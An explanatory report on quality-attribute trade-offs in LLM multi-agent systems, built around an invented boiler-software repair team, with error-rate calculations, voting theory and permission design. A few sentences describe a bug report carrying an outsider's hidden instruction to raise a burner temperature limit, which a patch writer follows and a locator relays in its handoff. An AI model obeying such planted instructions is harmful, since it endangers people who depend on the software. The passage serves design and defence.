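# Quality attributes in the design of LLM-based multi-agent systems: reliability, safety, maintainability and their trade-offs

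## What multi-agent systems and quality attributes are

A multi-agent system based on large language models is software in which two or more language-model agents divide a task and exchange messages or work products. Researchers have built such systems to gather software requirements, translate code between programming languages and develop whole programs. Quality attributes are the properties, apart from its functions, by which engineers judge a system. They include reliability (how often it fails), safety (whether it endangers anyone) and maintainability (how hard it is to change). Builders can rarely improve every attribute at once, so they have to decide which ones to prioritize.

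### Agents and their arrangements

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. To act, it writes a request to use a tool, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, and the surrounding software carries out the request and can return the result to the model (Weber, 2026, *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*). An agent repeats this in a loop. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) divides each turn of the loop into observing the current state, reasoning about it, acting, and updating a memory. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) puts a check between the decision and the action, and makes it stricter for actions that are harder to undo. The agent can read a file immediately, but a payment or a software release needs more evidence or a person's consent.

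The word "agent" has no settled meaning. Weber applies it to any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, and notes that others require tools, planning or some control over what happens next. In this report, "agent" has the narrower sense of a language model that works in a loop, choosing actions, using tools and reading the results. An agent's base model is the language model it runs on, and several agents can share one.

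The running example is an invented code-repair team that maintains the software controlling heating boilers in apartment blocks. When a bug report arrives, a locator finds the faulty lines, a patch writer changes them, a tester runs the program's tests on the changed version, and an approver decides whether the patch goes into the product. The tester and the approver are checking agents because they judge another agent's output. A handoff occurs each time one agent passes work, and any accompanying context, to the next.

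The simplest way to arrange the four is in a fixed sequence. The builder sets the order in advance, perhaps with a branch that returns a failed patch to the patch writer, and no model can change it. MetaGPT, which develops entire programs, is one example, and the survey *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) classes it as a chain with static roles. A fixed sequence is easy to follow, but a misspelt label on a screen goes through the same steps as a crash that involves five files.

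An orchestrator is an agent or program that assigns work to others and collects their results. It can adapt the steps to the job. For example, it might skip the locator for the misspelt label and run three locators in parallel for the crash. In a more elaborate version, the workers report back and the planning agent revises its plan. A router is simpler, as it only identifies the type of task and passes it to a ready-made specialist. According to *From Prompt-Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (2026), central control makes the orchestrator a single point of failure and a possible bottleneck.

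In a group chat, all the agents write into one shared conversation. In Microsoft's version, a manager controls the flow of the conversation, so control can be as central as with an orchestrator. The two designs differ in how much each agent reads. If the repair team used a group chat, the approver would see the patch writer's doubts as well as the finished patch, but would also have to read everything else in the conversation.

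In both debate and voting, several agents work on the same question. In a debate, the agents answer, read each other's answers and respond, until a rule or another agent decides the final answer. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, 2026) describes debates by who takes part, how they exchange views and how they reach agreement. It finds that most designs decide by vote, and that designers adopted this by convention, without systematic comparison. Agents can also vote without debating. In one arrangement in *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model* (2026), three agents answer independently and a mechanical rule combines their answers without another model call. In another, three agents interact for two rounds, which takes six calls, and then vote. Voting suits short answers better than patches, because two correct patches seldom match word for word. A repair team with three patch writers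 would therefore need a rule that compares what the patched programs do.

These arrangements are now ordinary building blocks. Microsoft's *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) announced stable versions of five of them in July 2026, including the sequence, the group chat and a manager agent that directs specialists. Another of the five is called "handoff", which Microsoft uses more narrowly than the sense above, to mean that agents pass control of the whole task to one another. Weber reports that central control dominates in practice, though the evidence is a set of case studies from a single framework platform. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) reports that real products usually combine two or three arrangements.

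Builders can add guardrail agents to any arrangement to check other agents' inputs and outputs against safety rules or access rights and block any that violate them. Weber treats guardrail agents as an addition that doesn't change the architecture, and therefore excludes their calls from the number of agent calls per task. Comparing designs by that number therefore misses the computation used for checking.

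### The nine characteristics in ISO/IEC 25010:2023

Engineers had a vocabulary for software quality long before language models. The current international standard is ISO/IEC 25010:2023, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Systems and Software Engineering* (2024) reproduces without changes. It divides product quality into nine characteristics. Three of them need only a line each. Functional suitability means that the functions meet users' needs, and it includes functional correctness, the accuracy of the results. Compatibility covers exchanging information and sharing an environment with other products. Interaction capability, which replaced "usability", concerns the exchange between a user and the system. The other six, with their sub-characteristics, are these:

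| Characteristic | Meaning | Sub-characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performs specified functions under specified conditions for a specified time, without interruptions and failures | Faultlessness (no faults in normal operation); availability (ready when someone needs it); fault tolerance (works as intended despite hardware or software faults); recoverability (restores data and state after a failure) |
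| Safety | Under defined conditions, avoids states that endanger life, health, property or the environment | Operational constraint (keeps within safe limits when a hazard arises); risk identification (recognises events that could lead to unacceptable risk); fail safe (goes to a safe state on failure); hazard warning (warns early enough for a reaction); safe integration (stays safe when joined to other components) |
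| Security | Limits access to data to those with authorisation, and defends against attack | Confidentiality (no unauthorised reading); integrity (no unauthorised changes); non-repudiation (proof that an action happened); accountability (traces each action to whoever took it); authenticity (proof of identity); resistance (keeps operating under attack) |
| Maintainability | Lets its maintainers modify it effectively and efficiently | Modularity (a change to one part leaves the others alone); reusability (parts can serve in other systems); analysability (maintainers can find causes of failure and foresee the effects of a change); modifiability (changes bring no new defects); testability (a feasible test can show whether it meets a requirement) |
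| Performance efficiency | Works within set limits of time and throughput, and uses resources efficiently | Time behaviour (response time and throughput); resource utilisation (stays within its allotted resources); capacity (copes with the required maximum, such as the number of users) |
| Flexibility | Adapts to changes in requirements, context of use or environment | Adaptability (to other hardware, software or settings); scalability (handles growing or shrinking workloads); installability (easy to install and remove); replaceability (can take the place of another product) |

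The 2023 edition of the standard adds safety as a characteristic of its own and scalability as a part of flexibility. In the standard's sense, a team of bug-repair agents scales if it can still cope when a hundred bug reports arrive instead of ten. This sense doesn't cover adding more agents to a single bug, which is a design decision that may or may not improve the repair.

The standard's treatment of reliability also fits language-model agents less neatly. A note to the definition attributes limits in reliability to faults in requirements, design and implementation, or to changes in context, because software does not wear out. But an agent can give different results on the same task even when none of these has changed, since its base model usually picks words partly at random. Run-to-run consistency, which means getting the same outcome when the same system repeats the same task, is therefore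 a separate concern, and it is not named among the four sub-characteristics of reliability. An agent team that fixes a given bug in seven runs out of ten may succeed or fail in a single test, so one test cannot show how consistent it is.

### Reliable but unsafe, safe but unreliable

Suppose residents complain that their boiler keeps switching off on cold nights, and the repair team gets a bug report with a request to stop this. The locator finds a line that cuts the burner at a certain temperature. The patch writer raises the limit, the tester confirms that the burner now stays on, and the approver accepts the patch. The team handles every such report in the same way, on time and without a crash, so it is reliable by the standard's definition. But it is also unsafe, because the limit was there to keep the boiler from overheating. No component failed and nobody attacked the system, so better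 fault tolerance or security would not have prevented the danger, which came from carrying out the request correctly.

If a team's tester crashes on every third job and its approver rejects any patch that touches the burner, most bugs go unfixed but no boiler overheats. This team is safe but unreliable, and it is safe only as long as leaving bugs unfixed does no harm. If the open bug is in the gas-leak alarm, leaving it unfixed is itself a hazard.

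Safety therefore depends on what surrounds the team. The patch with the raised limit endangers nobody as long as it runs on a simulated boiler, but the team is equally reliable whether the boiler is simulated or real. Al-Refai and colleagues, who write about critical systems such as power grids and vehicles, also treat safety and reliability as separate dimensions of trust. Some agent researchers, however, define reliability more broadly to include safety.

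Security overlaps with safety when somebody causes the harm on purpose. If a bug report contains an outsider's hidden instruction to raise the limit, and the patch writer follows it, a security failure leads to a safety failure.

### From a wish to a requirement

Such definitions do not tell a builder whether a system is good enough. In *Understanding Quality Attributes*, the teaching slides for their software architecture textbook, Bass, Clements and Kazman call it meaningless to say that a system will be "modifiable", since no test could settle the claim. They also complain that people waste time arguing over which attribute a concern belongs to. They address both problems with quality attribute scenarios. Each scenario specifies a stimulus (something that happens to the system), the response the system should give, and a measure of whether the response was good enough. It also specifies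 the source of the stimulus, the conditions at the time, and the part of the system involved.

Three vague wishes for the repair team might become the following. The numbers are invented, and a real team would have to argue about them.

| Wish | Stimulus | Response | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It should be reliable" | The tester crashes in the middle of a repair during normal operation | The software restarts the tester on the same patch and the repair continues | Of 100 deliberate crashes, at least 95 end in a finished repair within ten minutes, and no patch skips its tests |
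| "It should be safe" | A bug report arrives whose easiest fix would raise the burner's temperature limit | The approver holds back the patch and alerts an engineer | Of 200 planted reports, none leads to an accepted patch without the engineer's consent |
| "It should be maintainable" | A developer gives the patch writer a new base model | The developer changes only the patch writer's settings, and the team passes its earlier tests | The work takes less than half a day and leaves the other three agents untouched |

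Even if all 200 planted reports turn out well, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. The reports also cover only dangers that somebody thought to plant.

Builders can take some measures from a draft companion standard, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2026), which gives formulas for the characteristics in ISO/IEC 25010. For example, mean time between failures is operating time divided by the number of failures, so a multi-agent system that runs for 300 hours and fails six times scores 50 hours. The draft sets no pass marks, because these depend on the product and its users. Builders must also decide what counts as a failure, because the formula doesn't define it. A wrong patch that the tester and the approver both let through is a failure too, but it may go unnoticed for months, so counting only crashes would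 overstate the system's reliability.

### What a trade-off is

A trade-off is a design decision that improves one quality attribute and worsens another. *The Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method* (Kazman, Klein and colleagues, 1998) describes how to find such decisions before anyone builds the system. Analysts collect scenarios and requirements, describe one or more candidate designs, and examine each attribute separately. They then vary parts of the design to find sensitivity points, where a change makes a large difference to an attribute. A part of the design to which several attributes are sensitive is a trade-off point.

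The worked example is also about heating. A server reads the temperatures of 16 furnaces and sends them to 16 client programs. Adding a second server cuts the longest wait after a control request from about 41 seconds to 21. Assuming 24 failures a year that each take 12 hours to repair, it also cuts the time without any server from 279 hours a year to 18. More servers therefore improve performance and availability, but they weaken security, which makes the number of servers a trade-off point. Clients must be able to switch between servers, which gives an impostor a way in, and with more servers, one of them is more often down and open to impersonation.

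The method can also show that a cheap fix is inadequate. Kazman and colleagues considered keeping one server and letting each client estimate the missing temperatures for five minutes. This barely changed the downtime when repairs were long, and no realistic improvement in the estimates would have brought it close to that of the two-server design. They advise readers to rely on the large differences between designs rather than the exact figures, which depend on assumed failure and attack rates.

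In the repair team, a second approver is a likely trade-off point. It might stop more of the dangerous patches, but it would add model calls and probably waiting time. If it can read the repository, it also gives an attacker one more agent to mislead. The method cannot be used to estimate the size of these effects without data on agents. Xu describes the trade-offs between autonomy and control, speed and reliability, and capability and safety as "not yet well understood".

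### Named, designed for, measured, traded off

Much of the confusion in the evidence comes from treating four different things as one. A quality attribute is *named* when designers state it as a goal. If the repair team's documentation promises "reliable and safe repairs", that shows only what its builders care about or want buyers to hear. Counts of attributes in published designs start from what the designers wrote. For instance, *Designing LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering Tasks* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) classified the attributes considered in 106 papers by the ISO/IEC 25010 scheme and found that functional suitability was the most common.

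An attribute is *designed for* when some part of the system exists to serve it. The tester, for example, is there to make repairs correct and reliable, whether or not it catches anything. An attribute is *measured* when the builders run the system and record a result, such as the share of 100 bugs that the team fixes in all of five attempts. That result describes the whole team, so it doesn't show that the tester improved the result unless the builders also make a comparison.

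Showing that an attribute has been *traded off* requires comparing at least two versions of the system on the same tasks, using at least two measures. The builders would run the 100 bugs with one approver and again with two, and report both the number of dangerous patches accepted and the cost per repair. If they report only the patches, the second approver will seem to have no downside.

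## What calculation and design theory predict

A builder can estimate how one approver is likely to compare with two before paying to run a hundred repairs with each. Part of the estimate is arithmetic on assumed error rates. The rest comes from work on voting, duplicated programs, modules and access control, much of it older than language models.

### Ten steps in a row

If a job takes n steps, each step is independently correct with probability s, and a single wrong step ruins the job, then the job succeeds with probability sⁿ. With 95 per cent accuracy at each step, a ten-step job succeeds 59.9 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰). To get nine jobs in ten right, the team would need about 99 per cent accuracy at every step. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) use the same formula in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, and point out that a system with a 1 per cent error rate is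 expected to fail after about 100 steps of a million-step task.

Reliability therefore favours short chains. Splitting a step that succeeds 90 per cent of the time between two agents improves reliability only if each agent gets its half right more than about 94.9 per cent of the time. The agents may well manage this, since a smaller job needs less context, but the builder has to check.

Neither assumption holds exactly. A later agent can sometimes repair an earlier mistake, and the steps of one job tend to be easy or hard together. Suppose half of all bugs are so easy that no step ever fails, while each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time on the other half. The average step is then right 95 per cent of the time. The team fixes every easy bug and about 35 per cent of the hard ones, so it finishes 67.4 per cent of its jobs. When jobs vary in difficulty like this, sⁿ is too pessimistic and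 doesn't show which jobs fail.

### A checking agent at every step

Now let a checking agent look at the result of each step. It catches a share d of the errors and wrongly rejects a share f of the good work. A rejection triggers one retry, which nobody checks. The share of first attempts that the checker sends back is

r = s·f + (1 − s)·d

and the step ends up right with probability

s(1 − f) + s·r

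The first term is good work that passes at once, and the second is retries that succeed. Each step takes one call for the work, one for the check and, in a share r of cases, one for the retry. With s = 0.95, the results are these:

| Checking agent | Step right | Ten steps right | Model calls per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 59.9% | 1 |
| Catches 80% of errors, rejects 5% of good work | 98.6% | 86.5% | 2.09 |
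| Catches 20% of errors, rejects 5% of good work | 95.7% | 64.5% | 2.06 |
| Perfect | 99.75% | 97.5% | 2.05 |

The second and third checkers cost almost the same, but one adds 26.6 percentage points over ten steps and the other adds 4.6. The gain per step simplifies to s(1 − s)(d − f), so a checker helps only if it rejects bad work more often than good work. A checker that rejects at random adds nothing and still doubles the cost. The gain also shrinks as s approaches 1, but each step still takes at least two calls, so a checker that was worth using with an older base model may not be worth using with a better one.

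These figures assume that a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt, but a bug that the patch writer has already failed to fix is probably harder than average. If retries after a real error succeed only half the time, the good checker's figure drops from 86.5 to 72.0 per cent. The calculation also assumes that every call costs the same, which is unlikely when one agent reads a single patch and another reads a whole repository.

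Most depends on d, and the checker's own accuracy doesn't settle it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share of false claims that two models both accept. If the models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, it is

p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁))·√(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the worker is wrong on 5 per cent of questions and the checker is wrong on 10 per cent of the same questions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.5 per cent of the questions, and the checker catches 90 per cent of the worker's mistakes. If the checker makes every mistake that the worker makes, both are wrong on 5 per cent and the checker catches none. If the correlation between their errors is 0.3, it catches about half. Shared blind spots are correlated errors of this kind, and they account for the difference between the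 second and third rows of the table.

Giving the checker a base model from another developer may do little to prevent shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true-or-false claims. With one method of reading the models' internal states, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another method, that share rose slightly. Judging fixed claims is also simpler than judging a patch, where the worker's own explanation may sway the checker. If a tester runs the program's existing tests, its errors are more likely to be independent of the worker's, because it gets evidence that no model produced. It loses that advantage if it writes the tests itself from the same misread bug report.

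### Votes that fail together

A team can also produce several answers and vote, instead of checking one. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 supports this approach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, if voters are equally competent, err independently and are each right more than half the time, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. Three voters who are each right with probability p reach a correct majority with probability 3p² − 2p³. If each is right 95 per cent of the time, the majority is right 99.3 per cent of the time at a single step and 93.0 per cent of the time across all ten steps, using three calls a step. This does better than the good checking agent, as long as software can tell which answers agree.

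Meyerson and colleagues took the idea further. At each step they sampled answers until one was k votes ahead of any other. If the right answer competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.95 and a lead of three votes, all ten steps succeed 99.9 per cent of the time, using about 3.3 calls per step. The required lead grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. With this rule, GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, solved the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which takes over a million moves, without an error.

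The puzzle suited voting unusually well. The prompt supplied the strategy, each step had one short correct answer, and errors rarely fell on the same step. In two runs over 10,000 sampled steps, no step went wrong in both. The system also discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, because errors in these tended to recur on the same steps. Even so, one step needed 18 rounds of voting.

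Bug repair offers few of these advantages, and independence is the hardest to get. Voters who never communicate can still err together because they share influences, such as the same misleading evidence. The three patch writers in a repair team would read the same bug report and the same wrong comment in the code, and would probably use the same base model. When the typical voter is more often wrong than right, a majority vote is less accurate than a single voter. If three independent voters are each right 40 per cent of the time, their majority is right only 35 per cent of the time.

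Software engineers met this problem in N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a voter takes the majority output. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified anti-missile system, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests before it was run on a million random ones. Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 per cent of the random tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

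The shared faults were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles gives the same result as comparing the angles, which is false at limited precision. More than one programmer overlooked a way in which three points can lie on a line. Using programmers from two universities did not prevent shared faults, since every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both.

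Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to one small application, and said that N-version programs might still be worthwhile, though less reliable than they would be if the versions failed independently. Some proponents of the technique attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that experiments cannot establish independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made programs so cheap to produce that people are again experimenting with many implementations of one specification.

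Language models share errors too. If N voters' errors have an average correlation ρ, they carry about as much information as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent voters. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that figure above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with about 94 per cent predicted for independent judges and 71.8 per cent for its best member alone. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven. The reference answers were majority opinions of 100 people, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates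 Evidence*, report a somewhat better result, with ten judges worth about 3.5 independent ones.

Code review is closer to the work of the repair team. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, had 28 models accept or reject items in four tasks, including a review of 357 short programs, 157 of them with a planted fault. The models gave single verdicts, without tools or a loop. Across the four tasks, the same model made nearly the same errors when asked again, and a majority vote of three such answers brought almost no benefit. Repetition probably helped in the Towers of Hanoi result because the errors there were of a different kind. When a model usually picks the right move, its occasional errors fall at different places each time and repetition removes them, but a model that misreads a program will misread it again.

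Different models help more, up to a limit. Li and Hai derive the error that would remain with infinitely many voters:

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and ρ is the correlation between the voters' underlying tendencies to err, which is usually higher than the correlation between the errors themselves. ρ averaged about 0.6 for models from different families. At that value, the combined vote of infinitely many voters, each right 95 per cent of the time, would still be wrong on 1.7 per cent of steps. Ten steps would all succeed about 84 per cent of the time, slightly less often than with the one good checking agent.

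*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) explains the limit in terms of shared failures. A vote among models' answers cannot succeed on a task that every model fails. On 63 hard programming problems, all 18 models tested failed on five, which caps any vote at 92.1 per cent. The best single model scored 82.5 per cent. Five shared failures are too few for a precise estimate, and the true share of problems that all the models fail could be anywhere from about 3 to 18 per cent. The cap applies only to choosing among finished answers. A tester that returns a failed patch with an error message can lead to an answer that none of the models gave at first.

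These formulas leave out one advantage of voting, which is that the right answer can win with fewer than half the votes if the wrong answers differ from each other (*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, 2026). But models sometimes choose the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average, and that a vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent while the best model alone scored 90.5. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the errors of more accurate models were more correlated.

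### Channels and the agent in the middle

Adding agents also adds communication. If any agent may address any other, n agents have n(n − 1)/2 possible channels, which is 6 for the four-agent repair team, 45 for ten agents and 190 for twenty. With an orchestrator between them, n workers need only n channels, so the orchestrator design scales better.

A group chat needs no separate connections between agents, but the amount they read still grows with their number. If each of twenty agents posts one message and the other nineteen read it, the models process 380 messages in a round. Sander, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, reduce this reading by having agents take turns and share only a short summary of what they did. Each turn adds one summary to the history, and each agent reads all the earlier summaries on its turn. The total reading after n turns is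 therefore still n(n − 1)/2 summaries, although these may be a small part of the cost.

However, the orchestrator is a single point of failure. It can crash, or it can keep running but give a job to the wrong agent or leave out a detail that the next agent needs. If it must direct each of ten steps correctly and does so 98 per cent of the time, the chain's success rate falls from 59.9 to 48.9 per cent.

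A backup orchestrator reduces downtime from crashes. If two orchestrators fail independently and each is down 1 per cent of the time, both are down together 0.01 per cent of the time. But a backup that runs on the same base model may well assign the difficult jobs just as badly. A backup also gives an attacker another way in, like the second furnace server in Kazman and colleagues' example. A group chat without a manager doesn't depend on a central agent, so it can carry on when one agent drops out, but a single wrong message reaches every agent at once.

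### Which decisions each agent should hide

Maintainability depends less on the number of channels than on what each agent's design must assume about the other agents. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compared two ways of dividing a small indexing program. The program takes lines of text, forms every rotation of each line by moving words from the front to the end, and lists the results alphabetically. The first division makes each processing step (input, rotation, sorting and output) a module. In the second, each module hides a design decision from the others. For example, one module contains the details of how the computer stores the lines, and the others can access the lines only through its functions. Changing the input format affects one module in either division, but changing the storage format affects every module in the first and only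 one in the second.

Parnas's rule is to list the design decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and to give each module one of them to hide from the rest. He calls starting from a flowchart "almost always incorrect". Following the rule makes a program less efficient because the modules call each other more often, unless special tools merge their code. Parnas supports the rule with a worked example and a class project, and he presents the claim that a program divided this way is easier to understand as a subjective judgement.

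The repair team is divided like a flowchart, with one agent for each of four steps. The decisions most likely to change are the command that runs the tests, the format of bug reports and the list of safety limits, and each affects several steps. If all four agents' instructions mention the test command, a new test framework means four edits. Under Parnas's rule, one tool would hide the command and return only the results, and one component would hold the limits. The builder could then keep the four steps without spreading those decisions across the agents.

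Natural-language handoffs make information hiding harder. A function declares what it accepts, and in many languages a compiler rejects calls that don't fit. Free text has no such declaration, so the next agent can come to rely on any phrase in it. Suppose the patch writer usually adds "checked on the simulator", and the approver tends to accept patches with that remark. If a new base model leaves the remark out, this unplanned dependency may cause the approver to start rejecting good patches, even though nobody has changed the approver. Any test of the new model therefore has to cover the behaviour of all four agents.

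Sander and colleagues deliberately let every later agent read the free-text summaries of all earlier agents, while each agent's detailed reasoning and actions stay private. This sharing is meant to keep the work coherent and avoid repetition. But the researchers suspect that later agents may adopt the framing of earlier ones, so that once the tester has endorsed the solver's interpretation, the approver has little basis for objecting. They did not test this explanation. If it is correct, the shared history is itself a common cause of errors and lowers d for every checking agent that reads it.

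Meyerson and colleagues instead give each agent only the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and require an answer in a fixed format. This makes an agent easy to test and replace, but it works because a move in the puzzle needs no further explanation. A patch writer that can return only a patch and a status code cannot report that the fix might affect the burner.

### Permissions and separate approval

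Two rules from security and accounting limit the effects of a bad decision. Least privilege gives each component only the permissions its job requires. Separation of duties prevents anyone from completing a sensitive action alone. For example, one clerk enters a payment and another releases it.

Under least privilege, the repair team's locator could read the code but not change it. The patch writer would edit a separate copy, the tester would run that copy without network access, and the approver could release a patch but not alter it. The surrounding software has to enforce these limits, because telling the locator in its prompt not to edit files doesn't remove its ability to edit them. The orchestrator needs only permission to assign work, so it would violate least privilege if it held all its workers' permissions and passed the full set on with each job.

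An agent with few permissions can still cause harm by sending messages to one with more. A locator that reads an outsider's hidden instruction cannot change anything itself, but it may repeat the instruction in its handoff to the patch writer, which can edit code.

Least privilege would also not have stopped the patch that raised the boiler's temperature limit, because the patch writer's job is to edit the heating code, but separate approval might have. If one approver misses 20 per cent of dangerous patches, two whose errors are independent will both miss 4 per cent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the formula from Gorbett and colleagues gives 12 per cent. Requiring both to agree also blocks more good patches: if each wrongly rejects 5 per cent, together they reject up to about 10 per cent. Li and Hai describe the same trade-off for approval rules in general, and show that stricter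 rules become worthwhile as a false acceptance becomes more harmful relative to a false rejection. Requiring both approvals is therefore probably right for changes to a burner limit, but unnecessary for correcting a misspelt label.

The second approval helps most when it comes from a checker that fails for different reasons than the first. An ordinary program can block every change to the burner limit, however persuasive the explanation, but it covers only the dangers on its list. An engineer can recognise unlisted dangers, but is slow and may stop reading carefully after many requests in a day. A missing permission halts a legitimate repair, and someone has to update permissions whenever an agent gets a new tool.

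### What each attribute favours and what it costs

The calculations are correct if their assumptions hold, but s, d, f and the correlations depend on the particular agents and tasks, so they can only be found by measurement. The last column lists the predictions that most need measurement.

| Attribute | Design choices it favours | Attribute that pays | Prediction to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Short chains; checking agents with evidence of their own | Performance efficiency: at least two calls a step | Checkers catch far fewer errors when they share a base model or a conversation with the worker |
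| Run-to-run consistency | Several attempts and a vote | Performance efficiency: three or more calls a step | Votes remove random slips but not repeated misunderstandings |
| Fault tolerance | Restarts; a backup orchestrator | Security: more components to attack | A backup helps with crashes but not with wrong assignments |
| Safety | Separate approval; fixed limits outside the agents; an engineer's consent for dangerous changes | Functional suitability and performance efficiency: good patches wait or fail | A second approver stops fewer dangerous patches than independence implies |
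| Security | Least privilege; closed test environments | Reliability and maintainability: missing permissions halt jobs, and someone must update them | Harmful instructions still spread through handoffs |
| Maintainability | One hidden decision per module; fixed handoff formats | Functional correctness: the format may drop context that the next agent needs | Changing one agent's base model alters the behaviour of the others when handoffs are free text |
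| Scalability | An orchestrator; short summaries | Fault tolerance: a single point of failure | Beyond some number of agents, coordination costs more than the extra agents contribute |

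## What designers of published systems say they prioritise

Designers who publish papers about their systems usually state their goals, which show the quality attributes they had in mind. The fullest count is by Cai and colleagues, who analysed 106 papers on multi-agent systems for software tasks in a study first posted in November 2025 and since revised. In their introduction, they name reliability, maintainability, scalability and safety as key attributes that a system's design directly shapes. In their results, 55 papers consider maintainability, 40 consider reliability and 13 consider scalability, but safety does not appear.

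### Choosing and coding the papers

The papers came from three earlier literature surveys and a keyword search of software engineering preprints. A paper qualified if it introduced an LLM-based multi-agent system that had tackled at least one software engineering task. For the first version of the study, two surveys and the search gave 236 different papers, of which 94 qualified. For the revision, the researchers added a third survey, *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering* by He, Treude and Lo (2024), and moved the cutoff from the end of September to 14 November 2024. This brought the total to 106 qualifying papers, all now more than two years old.

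One researcher read each paper in full and recorded its main task and every quality attribute, design pattern and design reason. Two others reviewed the records, and the three settled disagreements by discussion. They sorted the attributes by ISO/IEC 25010:2023 and the patterns by Liu and colleagues' *Agent Design Pattern Catalogue* (2024), adding a category when nothing in the catalogue matched. They had no ready-made scheme for the reasons, so they grouped similar statements into their own categories.

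Cai and colleagues could draw an attribute from any part of a paper, including the title and abstract, so the bar for "considering" one is low. As evidence that one code-review system was meant to save resources, they quote its designers, who "posit" that it will make quality assurance more efficient, precise and cost-effective. The study therefore counts attributes that designers named or designed for, whether or not their systems achieved them. It leaves the effect of design choices on quality to future work.

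Nearly half of the systems (49) generate code. Another 27 locate faults, repair programs or maintain software, which is the work most like the boiler repair team's, and 11 develop whole programs. The remaining 19 mostly test or review code or gather requirements. Most of the systems are research prototypes, although an industrial partner uses GoNoGo to help decide when automotive software is ready for release. A few systems are close to a single agent working alone. In Reflexion, for example, the coding agent examines its own failed test, explains what may have gone wrong and revises its code.

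### What the totals hide

| Characteristic | Papers | Share of 106 | Sub-characteristics, with number of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional suitability | 101 | 95.3% | Correctness 97; completeness 26; appropriateness 12 |
| Maintainability | 55 | 51.9% | Modularity 53; analysability 5; reusability 2 |
| Performance efficiency | 51 | 48.1% | Resource utilisation 29; time behaviour 29; capacity 11 |
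| Reliability | 40 | 37.7% | Fault tolerance 24; faultlessness 16 |
| Flexibility | 30 | 28.3% | Adaptability 21; scalability 13 |
| Compatibility | 12 | 11.3% | Interoperability 10; co-existence 7 |
| Security | 10 | 9.4% | Confidentiality 9; integrity 1 |
| Interaction capability | 9 | 8.5% | Operability 5; user engagement 5 |
| Safety | No category | – | – |

Small differences in this ranking mean little. In the first version, performance efficiency was slightly ahead of maintainability, and adding 12 papers reversed the order.

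Maintainability appears to be a widespread concern mainly because 53 of the 55 papers that address it consider modularity, or how a system is divided into parts. Only five consider analysability, or how a maintainer would find the part that had gone wrong, and none considers testability or modifiability.

Even the modularity count includes both weak and strong cases. The study cites AgentFL, which locates faults, as an example of modularity because it splits the search into phases and gives each phase specialised agents. That isn't enough by Parnas's standard, because separate steps can still share every decision that is likely to change. MASAI, which maintains software, comes closer. One of its agents finds a test template and the command that runs the test, then passes both to the agent that reproduces the reported bug. Developers can change how the first agent finds the template without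 changing the second agent, as long as the output format stays the same.

The reasons designers give also suggest that few of them divided their systems mainly to make maintenance easier. The most common reason is to improve the quality of generated code (51 papers), followed by imitating how people do the task (31). Most of the rest are saving resources, speeding up the work, making the task easier, adapting to different environments and producing more varied results. None of the eight categories covers making the system easier to correct or change, although adaptability comes close. The researchers built these categories from the papers' own statements, whereas they took "maintainability" from the ISO scheme. Many designers may have divided the work to get better code and ended up with a more modular system as a by-product.

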